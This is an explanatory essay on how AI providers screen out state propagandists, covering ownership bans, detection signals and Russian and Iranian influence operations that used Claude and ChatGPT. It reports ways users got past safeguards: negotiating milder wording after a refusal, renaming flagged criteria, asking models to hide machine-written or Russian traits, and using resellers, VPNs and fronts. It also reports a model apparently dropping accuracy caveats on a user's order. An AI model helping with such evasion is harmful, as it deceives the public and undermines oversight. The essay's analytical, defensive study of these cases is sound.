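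The numerical test in Anthropic's 2025 announcement referred only to stakes held by companies, which left some doubt about whether it covered a European media firm owned by one man in Moscow. EconoTimes reports that an updated policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, covers entities majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported region. Anthropic described the update as a clarification.

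Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the company will find out who owns a customer. By July 2026 Anthropic was conceding that the ban was hard to enforce and had just started to block ways around it, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. The ban would probably stop a Chinese state broadcaster's production company in London from openly buying a business account, but it would do little about a freelancer who opens a personal account and sells his copy to that company.

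An Anthropic executive estimated the revenue lost to its ban on Chinese-owned entities at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called the ban the first formal public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. Within hours, the Chinese company Zhipu released tools for moving from Claude to its own, much cheaper models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

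### How OpenAI and Google differ

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using its services in or for the benefit of any country under American embargo, or for the benefit of any person or entity with whom trade law prohibits or restricts dealings. The terms have no rule about customers whose owners come from an unsupported region. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists the parent companies for alleged links to the Chinese military, but the listing does not make the sales illegal, according to *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026).

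OpenAI said in its defence that it admits Chinese-owned customers only where it can monitor their compliance, and that it considers more than a company's origin. The month before, it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and had informed the American authorities. Google cited its "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). Its terms allow use in Singapore and Hong Kong and forbid distillation. According to InternetUA, Google also conceded that geographic restrictions are easy to get around and are not enough by themselves.

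Anthropic's approach turns away many lawful customers, but it lets staff refuse a state-owned company before it has done anything wrong. OpenAI's and Google's approach depends more on noticing misuse afterwards. Distillation is probably easier to notice than propaganda because it takes a very large number of requests, while propaganda may take a few dozen a day.

### Rules about conduct

A provider can also exclude a propagandist for what he does, without establishing whom he works for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids creating fake personas and news outlets, and concealing who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion. It also bans networks of sites that pose as unconnected sources, including those built to influence what search engines and AI systems find. A contractor who removes the signs of Russian origin from an article and passes it to a supposedly independent channel breaks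 these rules even if no one can prove that Moscow pays him.

Rules against hidden sponsorship and false content apply less well to state media that publish under their own name. An RT employee who uses Claude to shorten a bulletin that will appear under RT's logo isn't hiding who sponsors it. If the bulletin is also accurate, Anthropic has to rely on sanctions law or its regional policy to exclude her, and for that it has to find out who she is.

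Synthetic voices and video come with extra conditions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, forbid customers to reproduce a real person's voice or likeness without consent. Customers who use its tool for creating voices must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin. A broadcaster that used such a voice in an unlabelled news report would break the terms even if the report were true. Providers may find this kind of breach easier to prove than a hidden sponsor, because a recording that still carries the markers is itself evidence.

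### Refusals by the model

Models refuse some requests, and separate safeguards can block an answer while the model is producing it. These measures work best when the request reveals its purpose. In an operation aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul, Claude identified a fabricated dossier as political defamation and refused to continue. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same dossier.

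Much of a propagandist's work involves unobjectionable requests, such as translating a headline or cutting a newswire item to 80 words. A model that refused such requests would be useless to honest newsrooms. A refusal is not good evidence against the user either. Under Anthropic's policy, running into a block does not by itself mean that someone has broken the rules, and historians and journalists who study propaganda presumably run into blocks fairly often.

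### Signals that give operators away

Automated systems search accounts for patterns, and investigators then try to work out what they mean. Anthropic says it found its Russian cases through "internal detections" and its Iranian ones through "internal investigations". It does not explain how either works, though its case reports include many of the clues.

The most specific clues come from users who identify themselves. The Iranian users named their institutions in conversation and produced documents with official branding in the footers. Investigators then confirmed some users' roles from public sources. In one case they also used telemetry, the technical data that an account generates. Such evidence can link an account to a particular office.

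Repetition is a sign of coordination. Anthropic noticed the network run by the French advertising agency in September 2025, when several of its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. In Bangladesh, one man's program repeatedly requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Providers can tell from such patterns that someone has automated the work, but not who is paying for it.

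Language and working hours are weaker evidence. Millions of office workers write in Russian and stop at 6 p.m. Moscow time, so these clues mainly help investigators choose between explanations once they have other reasons to be suspicious.

Some investigations start with a tip from a journalist, a government or another company. The tip may include a web address or the name of a front organisation, which the provider can search for in its own records. Tips are valuable because propagandists are rare among a large provider's users.

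### Why detectors need human help

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has a billion accounts, of which 10,000 belong to state propagandists. An automated detector flags 90% of those 10,000 accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Propagandists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 998,990,010 |

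The detector flags about 1,009,000 accounts, of which 9,000, or about 0.9%, belong to propagandists. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would ban about 111 innocent people for each propagandist. Innocent users outnumber propagandists by almost 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

A better detector would help, but for half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 111,000, compared with one in 1,000 in the example.

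The provider also can't simply have its staff review every flag. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 168,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for a hundred people. Hurried reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed every flagged propagandist but also wrongly confirmed 1% of the flagged innocent users, they would ban about 10,000 innocent people and 9,000 propagandists.

Combining signals works better. Suppose a second signal, unrelated to the first, appears in half of the propagandists' accounts and in 0.1% of the others. About 4,500 propagandists and 1,000 innocent users would show both signals, so 82% of the flagged accounts would belong to propagandists. But the provider would now miss more than half of the propagandists. Real signals are also seldom unrelated. An exiled Russian newspaper writes about the same subjects as a state outlet, in the same language and often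 at the same hours, so it could easily show both signals.

A good tip makes a detector's flags more reliable without any change to the software, because propagandists make up a larger share of the accounts it checks. Suppose a researcher sends the provider a list of 200 accounts, half of which belong to propagandists. A detector that flags 90% of propagandists and 0.1% of innocent users would flag 90 propagandists and, on average, 0.1 innocent users, so nearly every flag would be correct. Investigators can get a similar benefit by checking accounts that share payment details or documents with one they have already identified.

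### Bans and shared findings

Providers can remove users with less proof than a court would require. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate their accounts when it suspects a violation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* normally require the company to give a business 30 days' notice before ending the contract, but allow it to do so immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service.

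Anthropic and OpenAI let people appeal. Appeals help a user with an obvious explanation, such as a stolen password, but may help an exiled journalist less. She would have to show that she does not work for the state whose propaganda she writes about, possibly without knowing what made the provider suspicious.

Anthropic's policy forbids banned users from opening new accounts or using someone else's, but they can still return under other names. The company expected the man in Bangladesh to try again, so it built detectors that can recognise his operation's behaviour under a new name.

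A banned operator can also switch to another company's model, or may already be using several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model, and gives this as a reason to share findings. Anthropic shares what it calls indicators, such as web addresses, social media accounts and code repositories. For the French network, it published a sample of the fake outlets and an identifier that tied them to a single account. Another provider can search its own records for these, which gives it the same advantage as the researcher's list of 200 accounts.

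The law and customers' privacy limit how much companies share. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement allows it to keep abusive content after closing an account, and to share related information where the law requires this or where it is reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. Companies that receive such information usually cannot see all the private evidence behind the attribution, so one provider's mistake could lead several to close the same person's accounts. Sharing also cannot prevent anyone from using a self-hosted model.

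### The cost to ordinary users

Critics of country blocks object that they mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with propaganda. A ministry can get around a block by paying for foreign phone numbers or using its staff abroad, while a student in Shiraz may be able to do neither. If one in 10,000 would-be users in a blocked country worked for a propaganda body (another invented figure), a perfect block would exclude 9,999 other people for each propagandist it stopped. Real blocks are far from perfect, as the Iranian cases show.

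There is little evidence about the people who remain excluded. In *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, an anonymous user in Hong Kong complained that OpenAI, not the local government, was blocking him. One complaint cannot show how many people are affected or what they lose. The Decoder notes that people in China can still reach Claude and ChatGPT through virtual private networks. Doing so breaks the providers' rules, and they could lose their accounts and everything stored in them at any time.

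Identity checks are a particular problem for dissidents. An activist who writes under a false name may be unwilling to give a foreign company her passport and a photograph of her face, even though Anthropic promises not to share verification data beyond its fraud prevention partners, except in response to valid legal process. The same check is much less risky for a propaganda contractor with a clean record and a foreign passport.

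The providers' best defense for excluding users in Iran is that the American embargo leaves them little choice. No such embargo covers China or Russia, so they need other reasons to exclude users there. Anthropic's argument that governments can compel companies to cooperate is plausible for a large Chinese technology firm but much weaker for a student in Chengdu who wants help with an essay. OpenAI's argument that it should operate where it can monitor compliance also applies to individuals, but outsiders can't easily judge how much better it can monitor a user in Singapore than one in Shenzhen.

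Providers can also argue that an imperfect block is still useful because it makes access slower and more expensive, and lets them remove a user for hiding his location without proving that he is a propagandist. But ordinary people in blocked countries hide their locations too, and strict enforcement would mostly remove those people. If OFAC issued a licence that named AI assistants, American providers could admit Iranian students. They would then have to identify the ministry's staff by investigation, as Anthropic already has.

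## Provider reports on Russian state media and contractors

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several Russian influence operations that used their models. The first report, which OpenAI published in May 2024, covered operations including the Doppelganger campaign. Some of the work went to outlets that the United States had already sanctioned. The users were mostly editors, contractors and people running front organisations, and they used the models for much routine work such as editing, translation and office paperwork. A provider that only checked customers' names against a sanctions list would probably have missed nearly all of these users.

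### Doppelganger and its hired firms

On 20 March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, and the men who led them. Its *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) accuses them of running more than 60 websites that imitated real news organisations, at the direction of Russia's presidential administration. The sites also copied the originals' cookie notices. Security researchers call the campaign Doppelganger, according to The Hacker News' *Cyber Influence Campaign* (2024).

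Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described four clusters of accounts that it had banned for working on Doppelganger's behalf. Each did a different job, so the operation may have had separate teams. One cluster wrote short comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG. Another translated Russian articles into English and French for a Doppelganger website. A third wrote and corrected French articles, and the last turned a German-language site's content into Facebook posts. The only refusals OpenAI reported were of requests for cartoons of European politicians and critics of Russia.

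OpenAI did not explain how it found these accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, which accompanied the report, partly credits years of published research by social media platforms and independent investigators. Such research was clearly useful here. Others had already tied several of the websites to Doppelganger, so OpenAI could attribute text from its models to that operation when it appeared on those sites.

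The case description does not mention the Treasury's listing or name either firm. Some of the activity came after the listing, since accounts that promoted one of the campaign's posts were created only in late April. If the users worked for Social Design Agency, or for a subcontractor whose work benefited it, OpenAI was providing a service for the benefit of a blocked party, which American law forbids even when the provider does not know.

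The comment writers reached OpenAI's models through a reseller, a middleman who passes on requests from people without permitted access. The reseller had links to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic and existed to get people in Russia around OpenAI's country block. Because the reseller was OpenAI's customer, OpenAI would not have found anyone connected to Doppelganger by checking its customer's name. OpenAI disabled the reseller's access, which presumably also cut off Russians who had nothing to do with propaganda.

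### Four accounts in state newsrooms

The outlets' sanctions status is clearer in the case Anthropic labels GTG-24015, in which four accounts produced copy for Russian state media. The United States had blocked the parent companies of Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT in September 2024, and the EU had banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting since 2022. Anthropic calls the outlets "sanctioned" but does not say whose sanctions it means.

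The former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts, and used it to write articles in Russian. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, so a reader who looked for confirmation would find several reports that seemed independent. The editor also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If the editor was already using Claude before the election, the account remained open for at least two months after it.

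A contractor with links to Russia took material from Telegram channels and used Claude to write it up in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. A presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo supervised this work. The contractor also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel, which made the Kremlin's views look like local commentary.

An employee of a state-owned outlet, apparently RT's English-language newsroom, prepared tickers, captions, voice-over scripts and headlines for live television. The source material came from Russian newswires, the Defence Ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed that at least one item went on air. It gives less detail about the account that served Sputnik Africa, but found a post on that outlet's X account identical to text Claude had written.

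An exact match like this is strong evidence that the text went from the account to the outlet, but weaker evidence about who employed the user, because published text looks the same whether a freelancer or a staff member supplied it. Anthropic found the accounts through its own detection systems and attributed the output to state media with high confidence, although the users had tried to hide their identities.

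Anthropic describes a user tied to Russian state media who, when Claude marked some claims as unverified, told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic reports no outright refusals in this case. Even if Claude had kept the caveats, an editor could have deleted them in a few seconds.

### A radio station in Bangui

Anthropic's other case of a Russian influence operation, GTG-04001, involved a Russian speaker in Bangui who produced material for Radio Lengo Songo. The mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the company. Anthropic linked the man to Politology, a former Wagner influence unit that the SVR is thought to have taken over in late 2023. He coordinated with RT, Sputnik's African service, the news agency TASS and the Russian House, a cultural centre that promotes Russia's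 interests.

He supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that favoured Russia and the Central African government and attacked France and the opposition. He also told Claude to avoid formatting typical of machine-written text. The operation got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a training programme for foreign journalists owned by Sputnik's parent company.

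The operation also used Claude for much of its personnel work. Claude wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The man scored employees' articles and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. When Claude flagged a political bias in the scoring, he gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

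Claude clearly refused only once, when he wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. He also tracked opposition politicians and forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and Anthropic mentions no refusals for either. Claude therefore seems to have refused the most dangerous request but done little to hinder the rest of the operation.

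Anthropic began its review after a tip from INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner, which independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The tip was probably important, because most of the man's output looked like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist. Anthropic does not discuss sanctions in this case, but RT's and Sputnik's parent companies were already under US blocking sanctions, so any scripts he wrote for their benefit would raise the same legal problem as the newsroom accounts. Sanctions on the radio station itself would have helped only if he had registered in its name or told Anthropic that he worked there.

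### Rybar's content farm and price list

Rybar, Russian for "fisherman", is a network of social media accounts whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported in February that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, at least some of them probably in Russia. OpenAI called the operation Fish Food.

The users wrote their prompts in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also produced batches of English comments. OpenAI found exact copies of many of these on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar, but could not establish how the text got there. Those accounts sometimes posted other material, so Rybar may have supplied the comments without running the accounts.

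Rybar was also looking for clients. The main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that included managing social media accounts, running an "investigative journalism" site about Africa and placing paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts concerned campaigns in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Madagascar, and one option for Madagascar was to inflame protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

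These documents are good evidence of what Rybar hoped to sell, but they don't establish what it sold. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals. OpenAI reports no refusals in this case and does not explain how it discovered the accounts.

OpenAI does not discuss Rybar's sanctions status either, but it links to an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab whose title refers to a "sanctioned Russian actor". That investigation ties Rybar to the news outlet REST Media, which the main ChatGPT user also promoted. A provider that screened for the name "Rybar" would therefore have missed this user if they had registered on behalf of REST Media.

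The February report also covers a user, probably in Russia, whom OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta. This person wrote articles about African politics that praised Russia, and many of them appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norwegian research records and found no trace of him. His photograph matched one on the profile of a St Petersburg law student. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and corrections from a manager. OpenAI did not name the user's employer, so readers cannot check it against sanctions lists.

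### Two front institutions

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a cluster of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The users were very likely in Russia and connected through VPNs. They had ChatGPT write social media posts, mostly in English, and told it to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian. One user also wrote for a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the EU. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at several countries and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of their activity.

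OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's own articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute's list of experts included scholars who had died before it was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that at least three of the council's current and former experts were on the list, and none of them had heard of the institute.

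The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank and that third parties' use of its publications does not prove cooperation or funding. This is reasonable for the ChatGPT accounts, which show that people in Russia promoted the institute but not that they owned it. OpenAI could not determine how the account users were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute. But third parties' use of its publications does not explain why the institute's own website carried copied articles and the names of experts who had never heard of it.

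OpenAI's investigation began with the social media posts and only later led to the institute. The company does not report any refusals or identify a sanctioned entity behind the campaign.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more elaborate operation, which the company named Dark Clark. The users worked from Russia, again through virtual private networks, and appeared to control an organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region.

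*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI inferred the users controlled the centre because they discussed its pay scales and decided whom to hire and fire. The local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They did real research and produced most of the centre's content themselves.

The users mainly used ChatGPT for reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But they did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts of audio recordings. The operation circulated a recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed the government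 was about to cut off water to La Paz.

The reports also described a hoax in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives claimed to have posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and Polish coverage of it prompted a response from a far-right member of the European Parliament. But the operatives also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are not reliable without outside confirmation.

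OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any Russian agency. The users asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, which suggests a connection to the group that Anthropic linked to the man in Bangui. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) also raises this possibility. However, the questions do not prove that the users worked for the group, since a rival contractor might ask the same ones. Anthropic's attribution is stronger because outside investigators had identified the people involved.

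### Editing, translation and hidden origins

In many of these cases, people chose the story and used the model to translate it, shorten it or change its tone. Anthropic calls this "AI as a newsdesk". The state outlets already had sources, editors and an audience, so a faster way to process copy was probably more useful to them than a tool for inventing stories.

Models have little reason to refuse translation or editing that looks harmless. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates is in a "gray zone", where a request for a translation could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. In the Russian cases, models mainly refused requests that looked harmful in themselves, such as requests to accuse real people of being militants. But sanctions law prohibits services to a blocked broadcaster whatever their content, so correcting the grammar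 of an accurate weather report is prohibited just as writing a smear is. A model that judges requests by their content will therefore help with a lot of work that the law forbids.

Another common task was removing signs of a text's origin. Sputnik's contractor made Russian material look like local commentary, and the Burke Institute's promoters disguised their Russian-sounding English. This makes the published text harder for readers, social media companies and search engines to trace. The AI provider is better placed to trace it, because the user's request may contain both the original text and the instruction to disguise it.

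A provider could search requests for the names of sanctioned outlets, but this would also flag journalists who translate or fact-check RT. A request to use a state source and conceal it is more suspicious, though the user still may not work for that state. Anthropic found that Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site run by a technology company in Istanbul, republished articles from Sputnik and RIA Novosti without naming them. The company sold its services commercially, and Anthropic does not suggest that either outlet had hired it. Sputnik may have gained some readers, but treating every such rewrite as a service for Sputnik's benefit would be hard to justify.

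Office documents such as employment contracts, price lists and reports to superiors often contain clues about who is behind an operation. They gave investigators much better evidence than propaganda articles, which seldom reveal who paid for them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Dark Clark operatives had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. A group that kept its paperwork off ChatGPT and used it only for translation would be much harder for providers to identify, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

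### How contractors and fronts get past name checks

The Russian operations used several arrangements that keep a listed name away from the account.

| Arrangement | Name the provider can check | Why the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with a personal account | The employee's | The list names only the employer |
| Contractor | The contractor's | The listed client does not own the contractor |
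| Reseller | The reseller's | The actual users never register with the provider |
| Front organisation | The front's | No list names it, and its backers hide their role |

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule concerns only ownership, so it does little about contractors. A freelancer who writes for Sputnik has no owners, and a marketing agency may be owned entirely by people no government has sanctioned. An AI provider still breaks the law if its service benefits Sputnik. To find out, it would have to know who the contractor's clients are, and company registers don't list them. Agencies are a particular problem because they may also do much legitimate work. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for instance, describes a Russian operation that appeared consistent with the work of a marketing company.

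A provider could ask business customers to name their clients. This would identify honest agencies that had not thought about sanctions, and a false answer would give the provider an easy reason to close an account. But a contractor who already hides his client from readers would probably also hide it from the provider.

Resellers are easier to deal with, at least in principle, because the provider can require them to identify their users and cut them off if they do not. But this only works for resellers that want to follow the rules, and the one that served Doppelganger existed to break them.

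Fronts also exploit the time governments take to list anyone, since a sanctions listing requires an official investigation and a front can be replaced with a new name and website. The Treasury says the network of imitation news sites began before autumn 2022, about a year and a half before it listed the firms responsible. Until it was listed, Social Design Agency could have opened an account under its own name and passed a check against the American list. The Burke Institute's website was also about a year and a half old when OpenAI exposed it.

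Identity checks may not help if a front employs people who do not know whom they really work for. A researcher at the Social Research Center, for example, could have applied for a ChatGPT account with a genuine passport and an address in a country that OpenAI supports, and truthfully named her employer. Even a long interview might have turned up nothing suspicious, because she would have had nothing to hide.

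Even if a provider discovers who is behind a front, sanctions law might not forbid the service. The United States has not blocked the Russian government as a whole, so the provider would still need to connect the front to a listed party. OpenAI did not have to settle this question for Dark Clark, because it excludes all users in Russia and bans covert influence operations whoever runs them.

Providers can keep their own watchlists of names that they and other investigators have uncovered. This works fairly well for a distinctive name such as REST Media, at least until the operators change it, but badly for a common name such as "Mia Clark". Indicators such as shared payment details are more useful in such cases because they still work when every name is different.

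## Provider reports on Iranian state institutions

Iran faces the strictest access restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude the country, and US law blocks its entire government, so a provider can turn away a ministry without first finding it on a sanctions list. Even so, in 2026 both companies reported that people in Iran had used their models for influence operations. Anthropic traced its users to three state institutions, but OpenAI could not determine who its users worked for.

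### Three propaganda offices

Anthropic groups three accounts under the label GTG-34001, each run by someone working in or for a different institution. One user worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), the ministry body with a network of cultural attachés. Another worked for the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in north-eastern Iran. That office ran a "cognitive warfare command room" from a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. All three operations invoked "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty.

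Much of what they asked Claude for was office work. The ICCO user produced officially branded planning documents, including a nine-part portfolio of influence projects abroad and complete organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The operations also produced manuals on how to build false personas, when to amplify a post and how to spot trouble early. The ICCO user wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that other people should appear to be telling Iran's story. Claude helped by writing posts seemingly from foreign authors or independent news sources, and hashtag campaigns seemingly from ordinary citizens.

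The Mashhad office already had a distribution network, called Manjanegh ("Catapult"). Dozens of activists in several provinces reissued the security services' public statements under personas with no visible link to those services. They paid to promote the reissued statements on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some tied to the Revolutionary Guards.

The Bina official repeatedly had Claude write in the voice of a Guards spokesperson. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operation also attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Someone who reads such a claim in a forwarded message probably won't check it on the institute's website.

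The operations worked in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and one plan aimed at 20 languages. Translation may have been Claude's most useful contribution, since a provincial office in Mashhad is unlikely to employ many fluent writers of Malay. Anthropic puts more weight on the planning, which it believes would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office. That is hard to judge from outside, since ministries wrote ambitious plans before they had chatbots, and many of those plans had no results.

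The evidence of distribution is clearest inside Iran. Anthropic saw the content in channels sympathetic to the Guards on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app. It also found a Threads account attacking a news outlet called Nawapress. The operations also used X, Telegram, TikTok and other international platforms, but Anthropic gives few examples of foreigners responding.

Some of the material could do harm even if it persuaded nobody. The users compiled databases of targets that named international officials and Iranian opposition figures, and wrote aggressive content about the Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority. Anthropic does not explain what the databases were for, and it mentions no refusals in this case. A list of exiled critics could help propagandists decide whom to mock, but also help the security services. The second use is a realistic worry because Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts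 Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that Anthropic also disrupted Iranian attempts to use its models to spy on dissidents and ethnic minorities.

### How the users gave themselves away

The users hid their location when they registered but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. A model can't tailor a plan for a ministry without that information, because the plan has to name the ministry and divide the work among its departments.

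Anthropic had evidence beyond what the users said about themselves. Public sources confirmed the roles of the strategist and the commander who led the Mashhad command room, and technical data from the account supported the link to the Bina official. The attribution is therefore stronger than in several of the Russian cases, where a provider could match published text to an account but could not confirm who employed the account's owner.

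Persian prompts about Iranian politics would have been much weaker evidence of state involvement. Anthropic's report also describes an operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. The operation used an AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes what appears to be the same operation, in which the operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. An automated detector that looked for covert political writing in Persian would flag both the Iranian state and its opponents.

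### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October 2026 OpenAI described an Iranian operation that it called "Bogus Bylines". Its operators placed opinion articles in real publications under the names of seven invented writers, including Ervin B. Hoskins and Sophia Gonzalez. The operators presented most of them as Americans and one, Noah Lamington, as a resident of New Zealand. Several had social media profiles, so an editor who looked them up would find a biography and earlier articles.

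The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to check the text against an outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions and, once the operators approved them, wrote a covering email to the editor. According to Antoniuk, the operators mostly wrote their prompts in Persian and connected through virtual private networks. Honest freelancers ask for the same help every day, so a typical request would have given the model no reason to refuse. The deception concerned who was making the articles' arguments, which, as Mina points out, were not necessarily false.

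OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized, though one had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The Washington Post traced how a column by "Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Mina recounts that the publisher did not check the author because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. PeaceVoice had not known about the deception and afterwards tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Those rules may not help much against invented authors, because someone using a false name can also submit a column that a person wrote.

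The earliest article dates from July 2025, more than half a year before the war. Publication sped up in March 2026, after the fighting began, and the articles generally dealt with the conflict, international politics and the consequences of American military action. The operators may have worked harder during the war, but editors were presumably also looking for more articles about Iran. The number of published articles does not show how many the operators submitted, so it can't be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

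The same operation wrote social media comments in Persian and English, often posting them minutes apart. The comments cast Iran as the victim of American aggression and suggested that Israel was an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), a German-language summary of OpenAI's findings, adds that more than two dozen bursts of hostile replies targeted Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Most comments received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

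The operators also had ChatGPT prepare figures for internal reports. They counted the views of the posts they had commented on, which made the comments look far more successful than they were. For example, a hostile reply under a popular broadcaster's video would be credited with the broadcaster's whole audience. OpenAI called this misleading, and it may have misled the people who received the reports.

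OpenAI could not say who was behind the operation, but thought it resembled the work of companies that run opinion campaigns for money. The inflated figures fit that explanation, because a contractor has to convince a client that the money was well spent, but an official might also inflate figures to impress superiors. Bogus Bylines is therefore good evidence that covert operators in Iran could use ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence about Iranian state institutions. The difference hardly matters legally for an American provider, because the embargo also covers private companies in Iran.

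Iran Journal reports that all the accounts were closed by August 2026, but the latest article OpenAI found appeared in October. An editor may have taken weeks to publish a piece, or another site may have reprinted an old one. The operators may also have switched to a different model or written the articles themselves. They had asked ChatGPT to revise their drafts, so they could probably manage without it, though more slowly and somewhat less well.

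### Wartime images and video

The best-known Iranian AI propaganda of the war consists of images and video, and no one has publicly identified the tools used to make most of it. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future reviewed this material in July in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). The report names an image tool only once, when it ties the profile picture of at least one fake persona to Freepik, an online platform that generates images. The persona belonged to Storm-2035, a network of fake accounts that OpenAI had earlier caught using ChatGPT for text.

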